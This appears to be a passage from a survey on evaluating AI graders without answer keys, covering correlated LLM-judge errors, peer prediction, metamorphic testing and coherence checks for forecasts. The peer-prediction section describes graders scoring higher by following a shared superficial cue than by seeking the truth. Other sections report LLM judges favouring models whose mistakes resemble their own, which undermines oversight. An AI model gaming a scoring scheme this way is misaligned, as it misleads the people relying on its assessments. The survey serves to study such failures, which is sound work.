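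The same problem can arise within a label. If some "b" items are harder than others for all the graders, their mistakes will cluster on the hard items, and splitting the test by label will not remove the dependence. To remove it, someone would have to know which items are hard.

### Irrational numbers as a warning

Corrada-Emmanuel argues that his method can detect when its assumption of independent errors has failed. On a finite test, every true score is a ratio of whole numbers, such as 412 out of 1,000. If the graders' errors are exactly independent on the test, the square root in the formula for *s* must also be a ratio of whole numbers. An irrational estimate therefore proves that the errors are not exactly independent.

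The theorem is true, but "exactly independent" is a very strict condition. The share of items that both graders got right must exactly equal the product of their accuracies. Suppose a test has 101 "a" items. Because 101 is prime, the condition can hold only if one grader got all of them right or all of them wrong. Two graders whose errors came from separate coin tosses would almost always fail to meet the condition.

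In the census experiments, the estimates were irrational in all 4,000 tests, even though Corrada-Emmanuel had worked to make the networks independent. The dependence in the test described above is also no larger than truly independent graders would often show by chance. Because irrational estimates appeared in every test, they do not work as a warning that helps a user decide which estimates to trust.

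The check can also miss complete dependence. Suppose three graders all miss the same 20% of items and get the rest right. Because they agree on every item, the formulas give each grader an estimated accuracy of 100%. The square root is rational and every estimate lies between 0 and 1, so the check finds no problem. Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges that a rational estimate does not prove independence.

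Impossible estimates are a more useful warning. Corrada-Emmanuel describes three tests of 1,000 items, each with 400 "a" items. On the first, which used artificial data, the method estimated 362. The other two used records from the UCI Adult dataset. On the second test, the equation had no real solution, so the user would have known that something was wrong. On the third, the method estimated only 211 "a" items and put one grader's accuracy on them at 80%, when it was actually 55.5%. These estimates are wrong but possible, and he presents this test as a success because some of the other estimates were good.

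With three graders, the assumption of independent mistakes is hard to test because the model can fit nearly any data. The eight possible answer patterns give seven independent frequencies, and the model has seven unknowns: the share of "a" items and two accuracies for each grader. A fourth grader raises the number of frequencies to 15 but the number of unknowns only to nine, which makes it possible to test the fit.

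Doctors often have several imperfect tests for a disease and no perfect one, so medical researchers have studied how well checks of the independence assumption work. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated four diagnostic tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. They generated about half a million data sets, varying the tests' accuracy, the sample size and how common the disease was. The standard checks detected a problem in 65–74% of cases, but they identified the dependent pair only 10–12% of the time and wrongly flagged the other two tests 50–65% of the time.

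A likely reason is that the model counts the dependent pair's agreement as evidence that both tests are accurate. It then overestimates their accuracy and attributes disagreements to errors in the other two tests. In the simulations, the model typically overestimated how often the dependent tests detected the disease by about 9 percentage points, and in some settings by as much as 40.

### What the answers alone can establish

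When graders share some mistakes, the simple formula usually misses only part of their error. Suppose three graders are each 80% accurate. They all miss the same 10% of items, and each misses another 10% independently. Any two of them agree on about 82% of the items, and the formula estimates that each is 90% accurate because it counts only the mistakes they make separately.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, consider a panel of language models that answer yes or no about each item. They prove that if we drop the assumption of independent mistakes and put no other restriction on how the answers relate to the truth, the answers do not narrow down the share of items that are really "yes". The models might produce the same mix of answers on "yes" items as on "no" items, and then any share from 0% to 100% fits the data. Assuming that "yes" items get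 at least as many "yes" votes as "no" items do does not help, because the two mixes could still be equal.

More data does not help either. If a method always reports an interval, and that interval is guaranteed to contain the true share 95% of the time no matter what the models are like, the method must report "between 0% and 100%" at least 90% of the time.

Outside evidence about accuracy can bound the true share of "yes" items, even if the models' errors depend on each other in unknown ways. Suppose the panel's verdict is "yes" on 30% of items, and earlier checks against known answers showed that it is right on at least 90% of items whose true answer is "yes" and at least 90% of those whose true answer is "no". The true share of "yes" items is then between 22% and 33%, according to the bounds in Chen and colleagues' paper. This works only if the panel is as accurate on the new items as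 on the old ones.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Language models have not learned separately from one another, which weakens the case for assuming that they make independent mistakes as graders. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) lists overlapping training data, shared architectures and reused prompts as reasons to expect shared errors.

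In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistake, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On the first, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On the second, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

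These figures measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, but what matters here is whether they tend to be wrong on the same questions. On a yes/no test, two graders who are both wrong always give the same answer, so the measure would be 100% for any pair.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree. This measure also works for yes/no tests. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups shared more mistakes. Harder questions explained little of the trend.

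In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured directly whether models make mistakes on the same items. Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. Each model was wrong on 28–36% of the items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

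The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means identical errors. Kohli converts this into a number of "effective votes", using a formula from survey sampling. For *k* judges with average correlation *r*, the number of effective votes is *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), which gives 2.2 for the nine judges. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would give fewer than 2.6 effective votes. Errors were also correlated among items with the same true label, for each of the three labels, whereas Dawid and Skene's method requires errors on such items to be independent.

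Kohli ran that method on the same answers. It labelled 70.7% of the items correctly, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote. On a different task with two possible answers, it did better than the majority vote, 89.5% to 88.7%. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

People disagree on some of Kohli's items, so a shared "error" may sometimes be a defensible minority reading. This cannot explain most of the effect, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer. The judges, which include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the best models available, but the trend Goel and colleagues found gives no reason to expect stronger models to be more independent.

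*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, found similar results with 21 judge configurations. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which made the panel worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Kohli found a much smaller gap, so choosing judges from several companies may help in some tasks and do little in others. The *SynthAVE* panel still outperformed each of its members, so combining judges can be worthwhile even when their errors are far too similar to estimate their accuracy from their answers.

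### Rewarding graders for agreeing

*Peer prediction* pays or scores each grader by comparing their answers with those of other graders, in the hope that honest and careful work earns the most. Rewarding agreement alone would fail, because everyone could answer "yes" to everything. One remedy is to reward the rate at which two graders agree on the same item minus the rate at which one grader's answer on an item matches the other's answer on a different item, so that someone who always answers "yes" earns nothing.

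On a yes/no test, this score is twice the quantity *c*₁₂ from the algebraic method. If the graders' mistakes are independent within each label, the score equals 2*s*(1 − *s*)*d*₁*d*₂. As long as the other grader has a positive margin, a grader scores higher by being more accurate and cannot gain by adding noise or lying.

If graders' mistakes are not independent, the scheme can reward them more for following a shared cue than for trying to find the truth. Suppose half the items are "yes", and two honest graders make independent mistakes and are each 90% accurate on both labels. They agree 82% of the time on the same item and 50% of the time on different items, so they score the difference, 0.32. Now suppose both ignore the question and answer "yes" whenever the text is longer than average, which is true of half the items. They always agree on the same item and still agree 50% of the time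 on different items, so they score 0.50.

Training can teach language models the same cues, so this can happen without collusion. Kim and colleagues tried a simpler kind of peer scoring that used the answers of one model, the judge, as the answer key for the others. It overrated models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company, because it counted shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked them wrong on questions that they got right and the judge got wrong. Subtracting the agreement between answers to different questions would not correct for shared mistakes, because these occur on particular questions.

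Judges that assess free-text answers show a similar bias. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B judged that the smaller Qwen2.5-7B was right 71% of the time and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B 67%. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

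### Where the independence comes from

Estimates that assume independence can still be the best option available. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (2023), a simulation study, found that wrongly assuming independence biases the results, but much less than treating one imperfect test as the truth. *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels* (Jung and Lease, 2012) compared several ways of scoring ten classifiers from a public competition using only the classifiers' own labels. For three of the four performance measures, the estimated scores correlated strongly with scores based on expert labels. Strongly correlated estimates can rank graders correctly even when every estimated accuracy is wrong, so this result better supports using them to choose a grader than to certify one.

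Trying several models of dependence and keeping the one that fits best does not solve the problem. According to a summary by the US National Institutes of Health, Albert and Dodd (2004) found in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* that, for medical tests, the estimates depend on which model one chooses, and one can hardly ever distinguish the models using the data. They later found that having true answers for even a small percentage of cases made the estimates insensitive to the choice of model.

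The census experiment succeeded because Corrada-Emmanuel controlled how the networks learned. He gave them separate records and characteristics, and searched about 100 of the 200,200 possible ways to divide the characteristics for one that made their errors sufficiently independent. He could confirm this only because he knew each person's true employment status, which his measure of dependence requires. He writes that the theory does not guarantee that three sufficiently independent graders can be built for a given task, and that users must check this each time.

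Whether graders make independent mistakes depends on what they learned from, which cues they rely on, and which items are hard for all of them. A description of the test includes none of this, and the test transcript can sometimes refute independence but cannot establish it. Someone who assumes independence and reports that a grader is 90% accurate is therefore relying on knowledge from outside the test, even if every number in the calculation came from the graders' answers.

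## Metamorphic testing and consistency checks between related inputs

Counting arguments compare several graders on the same items. A tester can also check a single system by choosing inputs whose right answers must be related in a known way. If the system's answers break that relation, at least one of them is wrong, even if the tester knows none of the right answers. Software engineers have used this method since the 1990s.

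### The oracle problem

A *test oracle* is a procedure that decides whether a program's output for a given input is correct. Many programs have no practical oracle, which engineers call the *oracle problem*. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. It is easy to check that the path exists, but in a large network it is hard to check that no other path is shorter.

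Their solution is to run the program again on a related input. If every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from A to C must equal the shortest distance from C to A. The paper includes a faulty program that overwrites its earlier distance estimates each time it reaches a new point, even when they were shorter. Suppose the direct link between A and B is 1 km long, the one between A and C is 2 km, and the one between B and C is 5 km. On the way from A to C, the program visits B first because B is nearest, replaces the correct 2 km with 1 + 5 = 6 km, and returns 6. From C to A it returns 2. The tester can tell that at least one of these results is wrong without knowing the true distance.

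A *metamorphic relation* is a rule for how the correct output must change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a given way. *MetaSpace* (2026), a paper on testing embodied agents, gives the example sin(*x*) = sin(π − *x*). If a program returns 0.84 for sin(1) and 0.91 for sin(π − 1), it contains an error. The relation would also expose a program that treats its input as degrees instead of radians, but it would miss one that doubles every sine, because the two sides would still be equal.

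Metamorphic testing follows the same procedure for any system. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou, T. Y. Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, divides it into four steps. The tester picks a source input, transforms it into a follow-up input, runs the system on both, and checks whether the outputs satisfy the metamorphic relation.

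*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) describes a case in which GPT-4 had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. GPT-4 first answered "neutral", then answered "entailment" when the input was paraphrased. The paraphrase should not have changed the answer, so the test reported a fault. The first answer was right and the second was wrong, but the test could not show which one was wrong.

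### What a violation proves

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, put the argument in a general form. Let *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ be inputs and *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ their true answers, which may be unknown. The tester needs a condition *P* on the inputs and a condition *Q* on the answers, both of which people can check, such that

*P*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) ⟹ *Q*(*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ).

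If *P* holds for some inputs but the system's answers to them violate *Q*, at least one answer must be false, because true answers would satisfy *Q*. For example, a forecaster who gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup should have given it at least a 50% chance of getting past the group stage. A lower figure would have shown, before the first match, that at least one of the two forecasts was wrong.

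The size of a violation also gives a lower bound on the size of the error. If two numerical answers should be equal but differ by *d*, at least one of them is off by *d*/2 or more. The bound on the two graders' errors had the same form.

The proof assumes that the true answers exist, that *P* holds for the inputs, and that *P* implies *Q*. Under these assumptions, a consistency check raises no false alarms, but it can miss faults. The *Gimitest* paper (2026), which describes a tool for testing AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, warns that metamorphic relations are necessary but not sufficient for correctness, and that many reveal few faults because they are trivial or too loose.

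### Chess

Fluri and colleagues wanted a way to evaluate systems that are better than any human judge. They tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than people and rates each position from −1 (a loss for the player to move) to 1 (a win). Chess engines are a natural test case because even a beginner can see that certain positions must have the same value.

The chess tests used four rules. Rotating or reflecting the board should not change the engine's evaluation if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. Swapping the two sides' pieces, along with whose turn it is, should not change it either. If a player has only one legal move, the evaluation should be the same before and after it. The evaluation should also stay about the same after the engine's recommended move.

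| Check | Positions | Ratings differ by more than 0.05 | Ratings differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swapped sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

Large failures were rare, but at least one rating was off by 0.25 or more in about 180 of the 200,000 positions (0.09%). Letting the engine search eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A genetic algorithm that looked for inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling. The failure rate in a random sample may therefore be a poor guide to what an adversary could find.

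In one of the paper's examples, from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, but put Black's chance at 0% once that move was played. Fluri and colleagues conclude that at least one of the two ratings must be badly wrong. This does not quite follow, because both ratings could be right if Black had a good position and the recommended move ruined it. The check proves only that the two ratings and the recommendation cannot all be right.

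Stockfish, another engine, also broke all four rules. Later work suggests that such failures partly reflect how long an engine is allowed to search. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team found deviations from every relation it tested on more than 40,000 positions. A second team reproduced this result but found Stockfish much more consistent when it searched more deeply and when the positions came from real games.

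Hu and colleagues tested six language models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with similar relations. They rotated 500 pawnless positions by 180 degrees and counted a pair as consistent if its two ratings were within 300 centipawns, the value of three pawns. No model was consistent on more than 10.6% of the pairs. The models often rejected the rotated positions as illegal, in 818 answers for the false reason that one side had more than one king.

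These failures probably have more to do with reading chess notation than with judging chess positions. GPT-5.1 was consistent on 73.2% of pairs when the researchers mirrored the board from left to right, and on 97.4% when they replaced the notation with a description in words. Five of the six models also ran without step-by-step reasoning, so the results may be weak evidence of what the best current systems can do.

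### Forecasts and legal decisions

Fluri and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 as forecasters, using 380 questions in 1,220 versions. They scored inconsistency on each check from 0 to 1 and called any score above 0.2 a strong violation.

| Check | Rule | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
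| Paraphrase | Rewording a question does not change the probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | Running totals never fall and sports records never get worse | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | The probability of *A* given *B*, times that of *B*, equals the probability of *B* given *A*, times that of *A* | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the researchers also repeated identical questions. Chance variation accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations.

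They then tried to make the models more consistent by changing the instructions. When they told GPT-4 to write the opposite question and answer both together, its strong violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its violations of the paraphrase rule rose to 17.3% and those of Bayes' rule to 68.6%. The samples were small (104 sets of paraphrases and 51 for Bayes' rule), so the increases may be due to chance. But the results didn't suggest that training a model to pass one check would help it pass the others.

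*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested a newer model, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini, on questions from forecasting websites. It still failed the negation check 58% of the time and the paraphrase check 56% of the time. These figures are not comparable with those for GPT-4, because the newer study used a stricter standard. Giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance was enough to fail.

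Fluri and colleagues tested a small language model trained to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. They paraphrased one fact in each of 500 cases and checked by hand that the meaning had not changed. When they chose the fact at random, the prediction flipped only if the model was already close to undecided. Half of the "no violation" predictions flipped when they instead chose the fact the model weighted most heavily.

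They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 real suspects. For each suspect, they made ten altered copies with a better or worse criminal record. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail to the original suspect but granted it to a copy with a worse record. This rate is much lower than the rate in the forecasting tests, perhaps because each file contained only a few facts and a simple rule would handle most files consistently.

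### Larger trials on language models and agents

Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 metamorphic relations for language tasks, such as "replacing a word with a synonym should not change the answer". They ran 36 of these relations on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, in about 560,000 tests. On average, the outputs violated the relation in 18% of tests, and the rate for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%.

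Finding a violation in a language model does not lead directly to a repair. In ordinary software, a failed test usually leads an engineer to the faulty lines of code. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an overview from the same research group, notes that in a language model the cause may lie in billions of parameters, trained on data the tester never saw.

de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, tested seven models as reasoning agents on 19 science problems, each in eight versions. They scored each solution by how closely its text resembled a reference solution, and counted a model as stable on a version if that score changed by less than 0.05. The most stable model, a small version of Alibaba's Qwen3, was stable 79.6% of the time. This measure can miss a change from one wrong answer to another that resembles the reference equally well. One of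 the eight versions also added misleading comparisons, which the researchers concede does not strictly preserve the meaning.

An agent that books flights or meetings needs a different kind of relation, because two different sequences of actions can both be right. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) therefore compares results, requiring that the agent achieve the same goal when two requests mean the same thing. In tests with Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, the agent completed 155 of 160 tasks with the original wording, and 141 after Gupta reworded the requests and added distractions.

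Gupta's benchmark still relies on an oracle, a program that checks whether each task succeeded, for example whether the right passenger has a confirmed seat. The check is easy because the whole environment is a small data structure that the agent's tools modify. Outside a simulation, someone would have to find out what the agent had done to calendars, bank accounts and other people's inboxes. Gupta's formal relation compares only whether the agent succeeded under each wording, so an agent that books the wrong flight under one wording and no flight under the other satisfies it, because it failed both times.

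### False alarms

Cho and colleagues inspected more than 900 of the violations they found by hand and judged only 62% to be real faults. *LLMORPH* (2026), a paper on the software they used, reports false-alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. At these rates, a violation is evidence of a fault but does not prove one.

The proof by Fluri and colleagues is valid, but its assumptions often fail when the inputs are ordinary language. The most common failure was a transformation that did not do what it was meant to, which made *P* false. In one test meant to add a harmless spelling mistake, the software turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?", which a reader may no longer understand. For the more complex transformations, the researchers relied on Hermes 2, one of the models under test.

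In other cases the software misjudged whether *Q* held. A second language model scored the similarity of two free-text answers to determine whether they meant the same thing, and the researchers chose the passing score after looking at examples. The model sometimes treated "unknown" and a paraphrase of it as different answers. Questions with several good answers also caused errors. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I.

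*GenMorph* (2023), a paper on generating relations automatically, defines a false positive as a case where both outputs are correct but the relation fails. Mathematics can rule this out, as in Cho and colleagues' example *x*² = (−*x*)², where a computer can change the sign and compare the results exactly. With language, someone has to judge whether two texts mean the same thing, and that judgement can be wrong.

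Repeating the test does not separate real faults from false alarms, because a bad paraphrase is still bad on every run. When the researchers reran the failed tests, for ten runs in all, 21% of the real faults and 23% of the false alarms failed every time.

### Where the relations come from

T. Y. Chen and his co-authors acknowledged in 1998 that metamorphic testing generally requires knowledge of the problem. How much that matters depends on the kind of knowledge. Some relations follow from definitions or the rules of a game, while others are claims about medicine, law or how people use words.

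| Relation | What supports it | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| sin(*x*) = sin(π − *x*) | The definition of sine | Never |
| Swapping the two sides in chess keeps the value for the player to move | The rules of chess | Never, if the tester also swaps castling rights and whose turn it is |
| The distance from A to C equals the distance from C to A | The definition of a two-way network | The network represents a city with one-way streets |
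| A sports record never gets worse | The meaning of "record" | Officials annul a record because of doping |
| Rewording a patient's complaint does not change the diagnosis | Knowledge of language and medicine | The new words suggest a different symptom |
| A defendant's race does not change the sentence | Law and ethics | The charge itself concerns race, as with some hate crimes |

Even in chess, a tester can get the rules slightly wrong. Mirroring a board from left to right puts the kings on squares from which they cannot castle. Hu and colleagues used 500 mirrored pairs. In 349 of them, at least one side could still castle in the original position but not in its mirror image, so the two positions were not exactly equivalent. The researchers kept only pairs that the chess engine Stockfish rated about the same, which means they relied on an engine to confirm the relation. Fluri and colleagues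 avoided the problem by using positions without castling.

Computer code also has exact rules, but showing that a change respects them can be hard. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) describes 14 ways to rewrite a program without changing what it does. To check them, the researchers applied each one to three software projects and ran the projects' own tests, nearly 43,000 in all. Every result stayed the same, but the paper describes this as "not a proof of equivalence", since the tests do not cover everything the programs can do. For some programs, a mathematical proof can show that the original and rewritten versions behave the same on all inputs.

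Relations about people are less certain to hold. Zheng and colleagues suggest that changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent" should not change its sentiment label. That is reasonable if the only labels are positive, neutral and negative. If the system gives a score instead, a higher score for "excellent" is correct, but a test that expects no change would count it as an error. Cho and colleagues warn that changing "great" to "superb" may also raise the score.

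A patient's home country can affect the diagnosis of a fever, because malaria is common in some countries and absent from others. The rule "a patient's home country should not change the diagnosis" is therefore wrong, although it sounds as fair as the rule about rewording. Nobody can discover the mistake by examining the test. A tester who uses this kind of rule brings knowledge of the environment into the evaluation, although far less than a full world model would contain.

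The rule about race and sentencing is a claim about how courts should decide. If courts discriminate, a system that accurately predicts their sentences will break the rule. The violation would show that the system is unfit to recommend sentences, but not that any prediction was false. Before using the rule, a tester must decide whether the "true answer" is the sentence a court will give or the one it should give. The bail experiment raises the same question because its prompt came from earlier research on predicting reoffending. Whether a longer record always means a higher risk of reoffending is an empirical question.

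Fluri and colleagues also say that their framework, as it stands, does not handle forecasts that affect what they predict. If a trusted system announces that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. In such cases, several different forecasts could each come true if the system announced it, so two answers can be inconsistent without either being false.

### Constant answers pass every invariance test

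An *invariance test* is a metamorphic test in which the output should stay the same. The relation is *f*(*x*) = *f*(*τ*(*x*)), where *f* is the system and *τ* is the transformation. A system that gives the same answer to every input satisfies this relation for every input and every transformation, so it passes however many invariance tests are run.

A chess engine that rated every position 0 would therefore pass all four of the checks that Leela failed. A bail system that always denied bail would never favour a defendant with a worse record. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the paraphrase check, and also passes the negation check because 50% and 50% add up to 100%.

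Real systems are rarely constant, but the problem also appears in milder forms. De Zarzà and colleagues report both how stable their models were and how closely the models' solutions resembled the reference solutions. The two Hermes and two Qwen3 models rank in exactly opposite orders on these measures, with similarity rising from 0.51 for the most stable model to 0.67 for the least stable. Someone who chose among these four on stability alone would have picked the model whose solutions least resembled the reference.

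Cho and colleagues had an answer key, so they could count what their relations missed. In about 37% of the tests, the model's answer to the original input was wrong according to the key. The relation caught the problem in 10 of those 37 percentage points and missed it in the other 27. A model that misunderstands a question often misunderstands its paraphrase in the same way, and then the two wrong answers match. (Some of the answers marked wrong were acceptable alternatives, so the true miss rate may be somewhat different.)

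Testers can rule out constant systems by adding relations that require the output to change. Adding "not" to a film review, for example, should usually change its sentiment. Relations of this kind were the second most common, after equivalence, among the 191 that Cho and colleagues collected. But a classifier that calls every good review negative and every bad review positive would still pass, because its answer changes whenever the right answer does.

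The tester needs at least one review of known sentiment to catch the reversed classifier. Hu and colleagues needed similar outside information for one of their chess tests, which used pairs of positions one move apart that should receive clearly different ratings. The rules of chess do not specify how much a move changes a position's value, so they took the expected differences from Stockfish.

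## Coherence tests for beliefs and forecasts

Many metamorphic relations rest on knowledge of chess, language or medicine. Logic and the probability axioms supply rules that apply to every subject.

A set of answers is *coherent* if it obeys these rules, whether or not the answers are true. A theorem shows that for every incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast scores better however the world turns out. The checks in the earlier sections have no comparable theorem.

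### What logic and the axioms require

For yes/no answers, logic requires that all of them could be right at once. A system that says "yes" to "A and B are both true" must also say "yes" to A and to B. Probabilities have to satisfy stricter rules, of which these are the most common in tests:

| Rule | What it requires | A violation |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.6 and 0.6 |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) is no more than P(A) or P(B), and no less than P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.7 for A, 0.8 for B, 0.4 for both |
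| Disjunction | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) | 0.5 for A, 0.4 for B, 0.2 for both, 0.9 for either |
| Conditional probability | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | 0.5 for A, 0.4 for B given A, 0.3 for both |

Checking events two at a time can miss a violation. Suppose a forecaster gives each of three runners a 50% chance of winning a race that only one can win. Any two of these probabilities add up to 100%, which is allowed, but all three add up to 150%.

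A complete test lists every combination of outcomes that the questions can distinguish, then checks for non-negative weights on these combinations that add up to 1 and reproduce every stated probability. The forecast is coherent exactly when such weights exist, and linear programming can find them. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that a forecaster who passes this test cannot fail any other coherence test on the same answers. The forecaster's answer to a new question can still be inconsistent with the earlier ones.

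The tester has to know how the questions are related, and sometimes that takes more than logic. Paleka and colleagues used a language model to screen their test questions. For example, they instructed it to reject a pair in which the first question is whether at least half the world's population will live in Asia in 2050, and the second is whether Asia will then have at least 3 billion residents. A yes to the first implies a yes to the second only if the world has at least 6 billion people that year.

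### The betting argument

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti treated probabilities as prices. A forecaster who gives A a probability of 0.6 should be willing to buy or sell, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if A is true. A forecaster who gives 0.6 to both A and not-A will pay $1.20 for a ticket on each. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the forecaster loses 20 cents whatever happens. If both probabilities were 0.4, a bettor could buy the two tickets from the forecaster for 80 cents and collect $1.

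A set of bets that guarantees the forecaster a loss is called a *Dutch book*. De Finetti proved that a bettor can construct one against a finite set of probabilities exactly when those probabilities are incoherent.

The guaranteed profit is a useful measure of how incoherent a language model's answers are, even though the model has no money to lose and could decline the bets. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) calculates the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee when the stakes add up to $1. Against 0.6 and 0.6, the bettor sells half of each ticket, takes in 60 cents and pays out 50, for a profit of 10 cents. The profit in dollars also equals the smallest margin within which every probability can be adjusted to make the whole set coherent. Here, lowering both by 0.1 is enough.

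Paleka and colleagues price violations differently. Their bettor trades with an automated market maker, which changes its prices as the bettor trades, so the profit stays finite without a limit on stakes. For a probability of *p* on A and *q* on not-A, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

This comes to about 0.010 for 0.5 and 0.6, and about 0.057 for 0.89 and 0.01, although the sum of each pair differs from 1 by 0.1. The difference is reasonable because, in the second pair, the chance of not-A is 11% according to one answer and 1% according to the other, which could matter a great deal if A is "the bridge will hold".

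### Every incoherent forecast can be beaten

The dominance theorem replaces money with accuracy. The *Brier score*, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives 0.6 to both A and not-A, and A is true, the total score is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If A is false, the total is the same. A forecaster who gives 0.5 to both gets a better score, 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, either way, without knowing anything more about A.

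The same repair works for any incoherent pair. Let the probabilities of A and not-A be *p* and *q*, and let *d* be the excess, so that *p* + *q* = 1 + *d*. Subtract *d*/2 from each. If A is true, the original score is

(1 − *p*)² + *q*² = (*q* − *d*)² + *q*² = 2*q*² − 2*qd* + *d*².

After the repair, both errors are *q* − *d*/2, so the score is

2(*q* − *d*/2)² = 2*q*² − 2*qd* + *d*²/2.

The gain is *d*²/2. If A is false, the same calculation with *p* in place of *q* gives the same gain. In the example, *d* is 0.2 and the gain is 0.02. When the probabilities add up to less than 1, *d* is negative and the repair raises both probabilities.

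De Finetti proved the general result for squared error, and the philosopher James Joyce examined his argument in 1998. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) extended the result to every continuous *proper* scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they really believe. The paper proves that for every incoherent forecast, there is a coherent one that scores strictly better in every possible case, and that for any coherent forecast, no other forecast scores at least as well in every case.

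The proof is easiest to picture for squared error. A forecast for *n* events is a point in *n*-dimensional space. Each possible outcome is also a point, with a 1 for every event that happens and a 0 for every event that does not. The coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of these outcome points, and they fill a shape with no dents or holes. Moving a forecast from outside the shape to the nearest point in it brings the forecast closer to every point of the shape, including the outcome that will actually occur. This lowers the total Brier score, which is the squared distance from the forecast to that outcome.

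Whether incoherence is penalized depends on the scoring rule. With absolute error instead of squared error, the forecast (0.6, 0.6) scores 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 whether or not A is true, and (0.5, 0.5) also scores 1. No coherent forecast scores below 1 in both cases, so the incoherence is not penalized. Absolute error is not a proper scoring rule, because it rewards people for exaggerating. Predd and colleagues also assume that the total is a sum of separate scores for each event. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) describes later work that drops this assumption but still requires continuity.

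The theorem shows that some coherent forecast is better than the incoherent one, not that all coherent forecasts are good. The forecast (0.99, 0.01) is coherent, but if A is false, it scores 0.99² + 0.99² = 1.96, almost four times as bad as the incoherent (0.6, 0.6). The only coherent forecasts certain to beat (0.6, 0.6) put A between about 49% and 51%. The second part of the theorem also means that logic alone can never rank two different coherent forecasts, so ranking them requires finding out what happened.

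### Coherence as a sign of accuracy

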